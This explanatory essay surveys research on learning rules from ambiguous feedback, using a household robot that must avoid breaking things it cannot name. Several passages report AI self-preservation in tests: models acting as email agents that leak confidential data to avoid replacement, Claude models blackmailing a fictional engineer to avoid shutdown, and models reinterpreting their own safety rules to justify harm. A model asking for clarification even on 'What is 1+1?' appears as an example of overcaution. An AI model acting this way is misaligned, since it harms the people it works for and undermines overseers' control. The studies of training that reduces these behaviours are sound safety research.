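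The rewritten instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time, in a test with only three objects and one preference at a time. Clarification also changed the quality of the masks:

| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that really were | Share of relevant numbers that the mask kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

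Clarified instructions produced masks with fewer irrelevant numbers, but they also missed slightly more of the relevant ones. The increase in misses is only about one standard error, so it may be chance. If it is real, it matters for a side-effect penalty, because a mask that leaves out *glass* trains the robot to ignore glass.

The full method still had a 21.4% higher success rate at picking the better trajectory than the earlier method had with ambiguous instructions. The researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so a typical round would probably do somewhat worse.

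This clarification step could easily go wrong with the vase. Suppose the owner guides the robot around the side table and says "Stay away". A language model would probably write "Stay away from the vase", because "vase" is the ordinary name for the object. But her detour fits the rules about glass and blue objects just as well. The word "vase" would come from the language model's built-in tendencies, but the later steps would treat it as her instruction.

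### Two reasons for the same cheese preferences

An explanation can also come before the examples. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a language model to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on many synthetic documents that discuss its spec and the reasons behind it. They do this after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour.

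Their simplest experiment used cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or no wider value. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese preferences.

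The two models generalized differently. The first preferred more affordable items in areas the cheese data did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but had no cheese training showed these values less strongly, so the cheese training also contributed.

This is good evidence that a stated reason can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The cheese preferences correspond to the owner's objection to the vase, and the two values correspond to a rule about glass and a rule about vases. However, each model learned its reason from a large collection of documents, while the owner made one remark. The values also concerned what the model says it prefers, so the experiment did not test whether a robot with a rule about glass can recognize glass or predict that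 a tray will knock it over.

### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues then tried midtraining on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a language model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. Fine-tuning used only short conversations, without the tools and long email threads of the test.

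| Model | Harmful actions before this training | After fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | After midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone did nearly as well as the two combined. Midtraining also reduced the number of examples the models needed, by a factor of about 40 on Qwen2.5-32B. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without midtraining. In a comment on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that these tests started from models already trained as assistants. The cheese experiment followed the intended order, starting from base models.

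They also compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the rules alone.

Reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. Qwen3-32B did it 6% of the time with bare rules, 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons.

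An owner can extend the rule "do not break glass" in two ways. She can add subrules about drinking glasses, mirrors and picture frames, which settle only those cases, or she can give a reason, such as that the dog cuts its paws on the pieces. A robot that knows about dogs and sharp edges can infer from this reason that a shattered china mug is also bad and that a bottle breaking inside a closed recycling bin is not. The reason can therefore make the rule both broader and narrower than its wording, but a robot that reasons badly about dogs and sharp edges could wrongly conclude that the rule does not apply.

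### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar work on Anthropic's models. In earlier tests, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced similar temptations and didn't give in. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

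Transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values while declining brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of them brought it to about 1%.

The comparison between 15% and 3% is close to a test of labels with and without reasons, because the assistant made the right choice in both sets. But the second set came from a model with extra instructions about honesty, rules and uncertainty, so its answers may have differed in other ways that helped. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their results.

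In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of temptation transcripts. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass the three tests.

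Here too, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Documents whose effects faded

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Korbak and colleagues made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose a good action and another on the same number about AIs that chose a bad action, while the third skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

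On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, good and bad examples led to similar behaviour, and on one, the model that had read about bad AIs behaved better. On tests where the models acted as agents, the average scores did not differ significantly.

| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of the model's own spec and the reasons for it | Stories, articles and other texts about AIs in fictional situations |
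| Training afterwards | Examples of the behaviour the spec describes | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |

The OpenAI documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so the difference isn't simply that one study gave reasons and the other didn't. But the OpenAI documents did not tell the model what its own rules were, and no later examples showed it acting on them. Li and colleagues found that documents without such examples were much less effective. Their training also ended with those examples, with no long stage of mathematics and coding afterward. The two studies tested different documents followed by different training, so neither refutes the other.

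Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. That training targeted harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would survive unrelated training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. A developer who teaches a robot a reason should therefore retest the robot after any further training.

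Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on example conversations improved results on all the safety tests, while midtraining improved results on most of them. Early midtrained models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Similarly, a robot may be able to repeat that glass matters and still knock over a glass.

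The Google DeepMind team also taught a model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, using only examples where asking was reasonable. The model began asking for clarification even in response to "What is 1+1?". The examples did not show when asking was unnecessary, which is the same gap left by an owner who only disapproves. The traits document that worked best explained when not to follow a trait, although the team did not test whether that was why it worked best.

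### Words with borderline cases

Even when a learner remembers a rule and tries to follow it, the wording may not settle a new case. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five language models whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the cases. Telling them how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement.

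In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's much more detailed spec. Any two of them agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a user wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One model accepted the response because it contained no false statements, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

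The scenarios in that study were deliberately difficult, and many of the rules in both studies use abstract terms such as "humanity's benefit". "Glass" is much clearer, so the robot should face fewer disputes. It would still have to decide how to treat a cracked phone screen, a fibreglass tray and a mirror that chips without breaking. If the owner has given her reason, the robot can check whether the phone screen left sharp pieces on the floor.

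### Reasons people give and reasons they have

The owner may also be wrong about why she objected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials per person, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. People missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected.

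Wu connects this to older experiments. In one by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in quality that did not exist. When Johansson and colleagues secretly swapped photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

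An owner probably knows her feelings about her own vase better than these participants knew their opinions of unfamiliar text. In studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Still, she might mention glass because broken glass is an obviously sensible thing to mind, even though she was upset about losing a present from a friend.

Asking the owner for a reason can also change what she wants. Wu cites studies in which people's later choices and voting intentions shifted toward answers researchers had falsely attributed to them. If the owner had no settled view, saying "because it was glass" may lead her to mind broken glass. The robot would then be right to protect her drinking glasses, even though her explanation about the vase was wrong.

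A robot can allow for mistaken explanations by treating her words as strong evidence instead of certainty. Suppose it considers only the glass rule and the vase rule, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Suppose also that the word it records is wrong 5% of the time, because it misheard her or she misjudged her own reasons. Recording "glass" then favours the glass rule by 19 to 1. If she later objects to a broken ceramic vase, and presses the wrong button 2% of the time, that objection favours the vase rule by 49 to 1. Together, the two favour the vase rule by about 2.6 to 1. A robot that had taken her explanation as certain would dismiss the objection as a wrong button press. Asking her to repeat the explanation would correct a misheard word, but she might well give the same mistaken reason again.

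## Acting safely while several candidates remain

A robot that can't tell whether the owner objected to broken glass or to broken vases can still act well when both rules agree, as they do about moving the brown stool. The choice is harder when every quick route violates at least one rule.

### Three routes to the living room

Suppose route A breaks a green glass bottle and route B pushes a blue cushion aside. Route C is a detour that disturbs nothing but lowers the score by 6. Violating the owner's rule lowers the score by 10.

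| Route | Loss if she meant glass | Loss if she meant vases | Loss if she meant blue objects | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: breaks the green bottle | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| B: moves the blue cushion | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| C: takes the detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the three rules are equally likely, a robot that minimizes its expected loss takes A or B, and has a one-in-three chance of doing something she forbade. If it instead minimizes its worst-case loss across the candidate rules, it takes C.

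The robot can do better than either by asking, "May I move the cushion?" If the owner says yes, she didn't mean the rule about blue objects, so route B incurs no penalty. If she says no, she did mean that rule, so route A incurs no penalty. After a yes, the robot can make this trip without knowing whether she meant glass or vases.

Asking whether she would mind a broken white ceramic vase is less useful than asking about the cushion, although both questions give the same amount of information on average, since each separates one of the three equally likely rules from the other two. If she wouldn't mind the broken vase, the rules about glass and blue objects both remain, and the worst-case choice is still the detour.

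### Measuring how much is at stake

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general formula for the worst-case choice. Let R be the candidate set, X the set of options open to the robot, and L(r, x) the loss from choosing x when r is the owner's true reward. The robot should choose

x\* = arg min over x in X of [ max over r in R of L(r, x) ].

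The loss that remains possible after this choice is

I = min over x in X of [ max over r in R of L(r, x) ].

They call I the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. When the use is planning, L is the regret, which is how far x falls short of the best available plan under r. In the example, every rule leaves at least one route unpenalized, so the losses in the table are already regrets and I is 6. Once the owner answers the question about the cushion, I is 0.

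The owner's feedback is too ambiguous for the robot to choose among these routes, according to the earlier test of ambiguity tolerance. That test has only two possible results, but I would also show whether the most the robot could lose was half a step.

The figure of 6 applies when the robot must commit to one route. If it can toss a coin between A and B, its expected loss is 5 under the glass rule, 5 under the rule about blue objects and 0 under the vase rule, so I falls to 5. Lazzati and Metelli's definition allows random policies like this. But the robot would still break the owner's bottle half the time. If she minds broken glass, a designer who cares about what happens on each trip may prefer the detour.

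Most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary candidate and plan as if it were true. A robot that happened to pick the glass rule would take route B and lose 10 if the owner meant blue objects.

A compromise between the candidates doesn't help either, because the best estimate of the penalties may not lead to the best route. Lazzati and Metelli show that when the robot has to output a reward, the best worst-case answer may not be one of the candidates. For the bottle and the cushion, that answer is a penalty of 5 each, which is never far from any of the three rules but matches none of them. A robot that planned with these penalties would accept a penalty of 5 to avoid a detour of 6, and would again risk losing 10.

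The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest preference that any candidate allows and reports the midpoint. In a small simulation with a person called Alice, the true strength of preference was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the candidates allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported 0.2. Its worst-case error was 0.82, half the 1.64 possible with an arbitrary candidate. Because the range included both positive and negative values, the feedback hadn't established which policy Alice preferred.

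### Treating a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward can be ambiguous too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt and not over grass. None of her test maps contains lava, so she never thinks to penalize it. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her reward literally, it will go straight through.

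Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what she wanted in the places she had in mind. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward w̃ if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true reward w\*:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, such as how much grass it crosses. The average is over the paths the robot would take in the training environment if it followed w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. No training path touches lava, so every possible weight on lava explains her choice equally well. The robot samples many rewards from the resulting distribution and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples.

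A designer might write a penalty of 10 for breaking a vase while thinking of a house where every vase is made of blue glass. A penalty on broken glass would have led to the same behaviour there, so in a new house the robot shouldn't rely heavily on the word "vase". In a similar case from one of the experiments, two sensors give matching readings of the terrain during training, but in the test one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive onto the lava, while the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors identify.

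In a harder test, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw numbers for each patch of ground. It still avoided the lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. It did worse when the reward used the output of a classifier that sorted each patch into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had the harder task of finding rewards on the raw numbers that would explain paths planned from the classifier's labels.

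Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and an arbitrary choice of one can determine what the robot does. Suppose moving a cushion scores 2 more than leaving it under one candidate and 1 less under another. If leaving the cushion counts as zero, the worst case for moving it is −1, so the robot leaves it. If moving it counts as zero, the worst case for leaving it is −2, so the robot moves it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features of the training paths worked best. Regret, as in Lazzati and Metelli's planning loss, avoids the problem by comparing each action with the best one under the same candidate. Here the greatest regret is 1 for moving the cushion and 2 for leaving it, so the robot moves it.

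Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected to fix this by having the robot ask its designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added such questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined them with cautious planning. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that changing the reward of a robot already in use requires extensive new testing. They think the method suits dangers serious enough to justify taking the robot out of service.

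### Locking what nobody has permitted

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) starts from the features of the surroundings instead of a set of candidate rules. The robot may change free features and must not change locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the owner says they are free. The bottle and the cushion are both unknown, so the robot takes the detour.

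The robot can then ask the owner one question about up to k features, after discarding any that couldn't affect its plans. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. It would dirty a carpet on the quickest route. The other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box first. The robot never asks about another box and another door because they aren't on any route that could turn out to be best.

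The method uses regret to choose which of the remaining features to ask about. For each possible question, it calculates how much better another question could have turned out under the least favourable set of true permissions. It then asks the question with the smallest gap.

The experiments used 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. A greedy method built each question in steps, at each step adding all the unknown features that one promising route would change. It often found the best question when the robot could ask about only a few features, but did worse as that number grew. Choosing the question carefully helped most when many features mattered and the robot could ask about only some of them.

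The method assumes that the robot can't infer anything about one feature from whether it may change another. If the owner says the cushion must stay, the robot keeps the bottle locked too and loses 6 on the detour. A robot that reasons from the three rules would conclude that she meant blue objects and break the bottle. It loses nothing if exactly one of the rules is right, but it loses 10 if she also minds broken glass. An owner may well have more than one rule, so I is 0 after a "no" only if the candidate set leaves out such combinations.

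Locking every feature works only if the robot starts with a safe route. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that starts without one. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists. This version needs a prior probability that each feature is free.

Suppose both of the robot's routes require it to move a chair. One also requires moving a lamp, and the other a plant. The chair is free with probability 0.5, and the lamp and the plant with probability 0.6 each. A robot that picks a route and asks first about the item most likely to be free needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the chair first reduces the average to 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

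If no safe route exists, the robot stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that stopping is unsuitable when some damage is unavoidable and the owner still wants the job done with as little damage as possible.

### A list of permitted changes

Alex Turner, who later worked on the penalty based on auxiliary goals, proposed a similar default in *Worrying about the Vase*, published in 2018 under the name TurnTrout. The robot learns a whitelist of permitted changes from videos of acceptable behaviour. It keeps probabilities for what each object is, and is penalized when its actions shift them in a way the list doesn't include, for example from "vase" to "shards". The list permits each change in one direction only, so a video of someone mending a vase wouldn't add breaking one to the list.

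In 100 random grid worlds with moderate sensor noise, an agent with a whitelist caused no side effects, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

A whitelist that includes no breakages rules out route A but allows route B. A cushion is still a cushion after the robot pushes it aside, so the robot incurs no penalty, and an owner who meant "do not touch blue objects" gets no protection. The designer defined a change as a change in what an object is, and so discarded one of the three rules before seeing any examples.

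TurnTrout describes other gaps of this kind. Passing a magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but it is still a hard drive. A robot that starts to represent a tiled floor as separate tiles may no longer count removing one as a change to the floor.

Whitelisting can also make a robot "clingy", meaning that it tries to stop other people from making unlisted changes. For example, it might guard old bottles that its owner wants to smash for recycling. In principle, the robot could ask her to add a change to the list when it notices that having to avoid that change rules out many useful plans.

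### Generating rival extrapolations

The methods so far need a designer to supply the candidates or the features. Stuart Armstrong wants the AI system to generate them. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he says the system should notice when properties that always occurred together in training no longer do. It should then work out several ways of extending its goal to the new situation, and either ask which one people meant or act in a way that is conservative under all of them.

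Generating the candidates is difficult because even simple data fit a great many of them. In Armstrong's example, each image shows either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. A person sees two properties that could explain the labels, the upper digit and the lower digit. A computer could also use the left curve of the upper zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Unlabelled images can show which properties are worth separating. If many of them have a zero above a one, the upper and lower digits are the useful candidates. Lee and colleagues' disagreeing heads also rely on this idea.

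The platform game CoinRun is a standard test. The coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, agents with ordinary training tend to ignore it and run right. The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that solves a simplified version of this problem.

In CoinRun, an agent that is unsure which goal is right can collect the coin and then continue to the end of the level. But in the owner's house, no route satisfies all three rules, so the robot needs a way to trade them off. Armstrong has suggested maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the candidate rewards, which penalizes a very bad result under one candidate more heavily than an ordinary average does.

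The result again depends on the zero point. Adding logarithms ranks the routes in the same order as multiplying the rewards. If the robot earns 11 points for arriving, minus its losses, route A scores 1 × 11 × 11 = 121 and the detour scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so the robot takes the detour. If it earns 20, route A scores 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 and the detour scores 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744, so it takes route A and breaks the bottle. The extra 9 points are the same for every route and every rule, so they shouldn't affect the choice.

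Armstrong accepts that some cases have no solution of this kind, because there are too many possible extrapolations and a bad choice would do too much harm. He thinks how often this happens is mainly an empirical question.

### Too many candidates

Worst-case choice becomes more restrictive as the candidate set grows. In the world of 16 outcomes, we can count how many it still allows the robot to cause after the owner has penalized the broken blue vase and permitted the moved stool.

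| Possible rules | Candidates | Outcomes that every candidate permits | Outcomes on which all candidates agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, vases or blue objects | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Any list of required features | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Any pattern of penalties | 16,384 | 1 | 2 |

With 15 candidate rules, the only outcome they all permit is the one the owner has already permitted, moving an object that isn't glass, isn't a vase and isn't blue. Increasing the number of candidates to 16,384 doesn't change this.

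Worst-case choice can lead to more damage if every route is forbidden by at least one candidate. Suppose the detour, route C, crosses the hall carpet, and the designer adds a fourth candidate, "do not walk on the hall carpet". The greatest possible loss on route C is then 6 + 10 = 16, while on A and B it is still 10. Adding one more thing the owner might mind has made the robot prefer to break the bottle or move the cushion.

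One option is to weight the candidates by how probable they are, but the robot then needs a prior, which is difficult to choose. In the original three-route example, weighting also means the robot never takes the detour. Route A has an expected loss of 10 times the probability of the glass rule, and route B has an expected loss of 10 times the probability of the rule about blue objects. The detour is best only if both probabilities are above 0.6, which is impossible, so the prior affects only which object the robot disturbs. If each violation instead has a loss of 20 and the candidates are equally probable, routes A and B both have an expected loss of 6.7, and the robot takes the detour.

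A designer could instead ignore candidates below some probability, say 5%, and plan for the worst case among the rest. A candidate with a probability of 4% has no effect on the plan, while one with 6% counts as much as the most likely candidate. Inverse reward design has a similar cutoff, because it checks only the rewards it samples. If it draws 50 samples independently, it will miss a candidate with a probability of 1% about 60% of the time.

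### Acting only where the candidates agree

The robot can also decide for itself when all the candidates agree, and leave the object alone or ask when they don't. As long as the true rule is among the candidates and the labels are correct, it never does anything the owner forbids.

The cost is how often it has to abstain. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the best possible result for a learner that must never be wrong. The share of cases it can decide is

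1 − P(the candidates disagree about the next case).

If all 16 outcomes were equally common, the robot could decide 6 in 16 cases with the three original rules, and only 2 in 16 with either of the larger sets. But in a house where it mostly moves brown stools, it would seldom have to abstain.

More labels don't always help much. Suppose the owner has 100 objects and forbids touching at most one of them. Each time she permits an object, the robot learns that this object is safe, but any object she hasn't yet permitted might still be forbidden. After 60 permissions, the robot must still abstain on the other 40. A robot that assumed every object was safe would make at most one mistake, though that mistake might be serious.

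The star number measures this difficulty. It is the size of the largest collection of cases where, for some rule, each case has a rival rule that differs from the first on that case and on no other in the collection. Here it is 100. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) notes that the rate of abstention is guaranteed to shrink only if the star number is finite.

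One model allows the learner a few mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions. Ordinary cases come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of strange ones, and abstentions on those don't count against the learner. If the learner knows the distribution, its mistakes plus its abstentions on ordinary cases grow at most in proportion to d² log T, where T is the number of cases and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the possible rules can produce every combination of labels. For the owner with at most one forbidden object, d is only 1. The trade is worthwhile if a mistake means a scuffed rug, but not if it means a broken heirloom.

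Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreversible mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it tries to maximize the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

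Under two further assumptions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can both approach zero over time. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to environments where the agent's actions have permanent effects on what happens next.

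What the robot infers from a permission depends on how it judges similarity. If it compares objects by material, it will treat permission to move a glass bowl as evidence about a glass bottle, but if it compares them by colour, it will treat that permission as evidence about a cushion of the same colour. The guarantee holds only if situations described as similar really do call for similar actions, and the owner's few examples don't settle whether they do.

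### Properties that no candidate mentions

Suppose a fourth route breaks the white china mug that belonged to the owner's grandmother. The rules about glass, vases and blue objects all permit this, so the robot computes a worst-case loss of 0 and breaks the mug. Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee doesn't apply, because it assumes the true reward is in the candidate set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly expect their method to work well only if its prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

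Locked features and whitelists give the heirloom mug some protection, since nobody has permitted breaking mugs. But if the owner says she doesn't mind an ordinary white mug being broken, a robot that has no feature for who owned each object will apply her permission to the heirloom too. Having the robot ask only about unfamiliar things doesn't help either, because the two mugs look alike to it.

The owner, however, can put the heirloom mug in a cupboard. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The robot shares some sample paths, and a person who sees a problem makes small changes to the surroundings. The robot doesn't need a feature for heirlooms or any knowledge of the owner's rule, but the owner has to predict from a few sample paths where the robot will go, and remember the mug before the robot reaches it.
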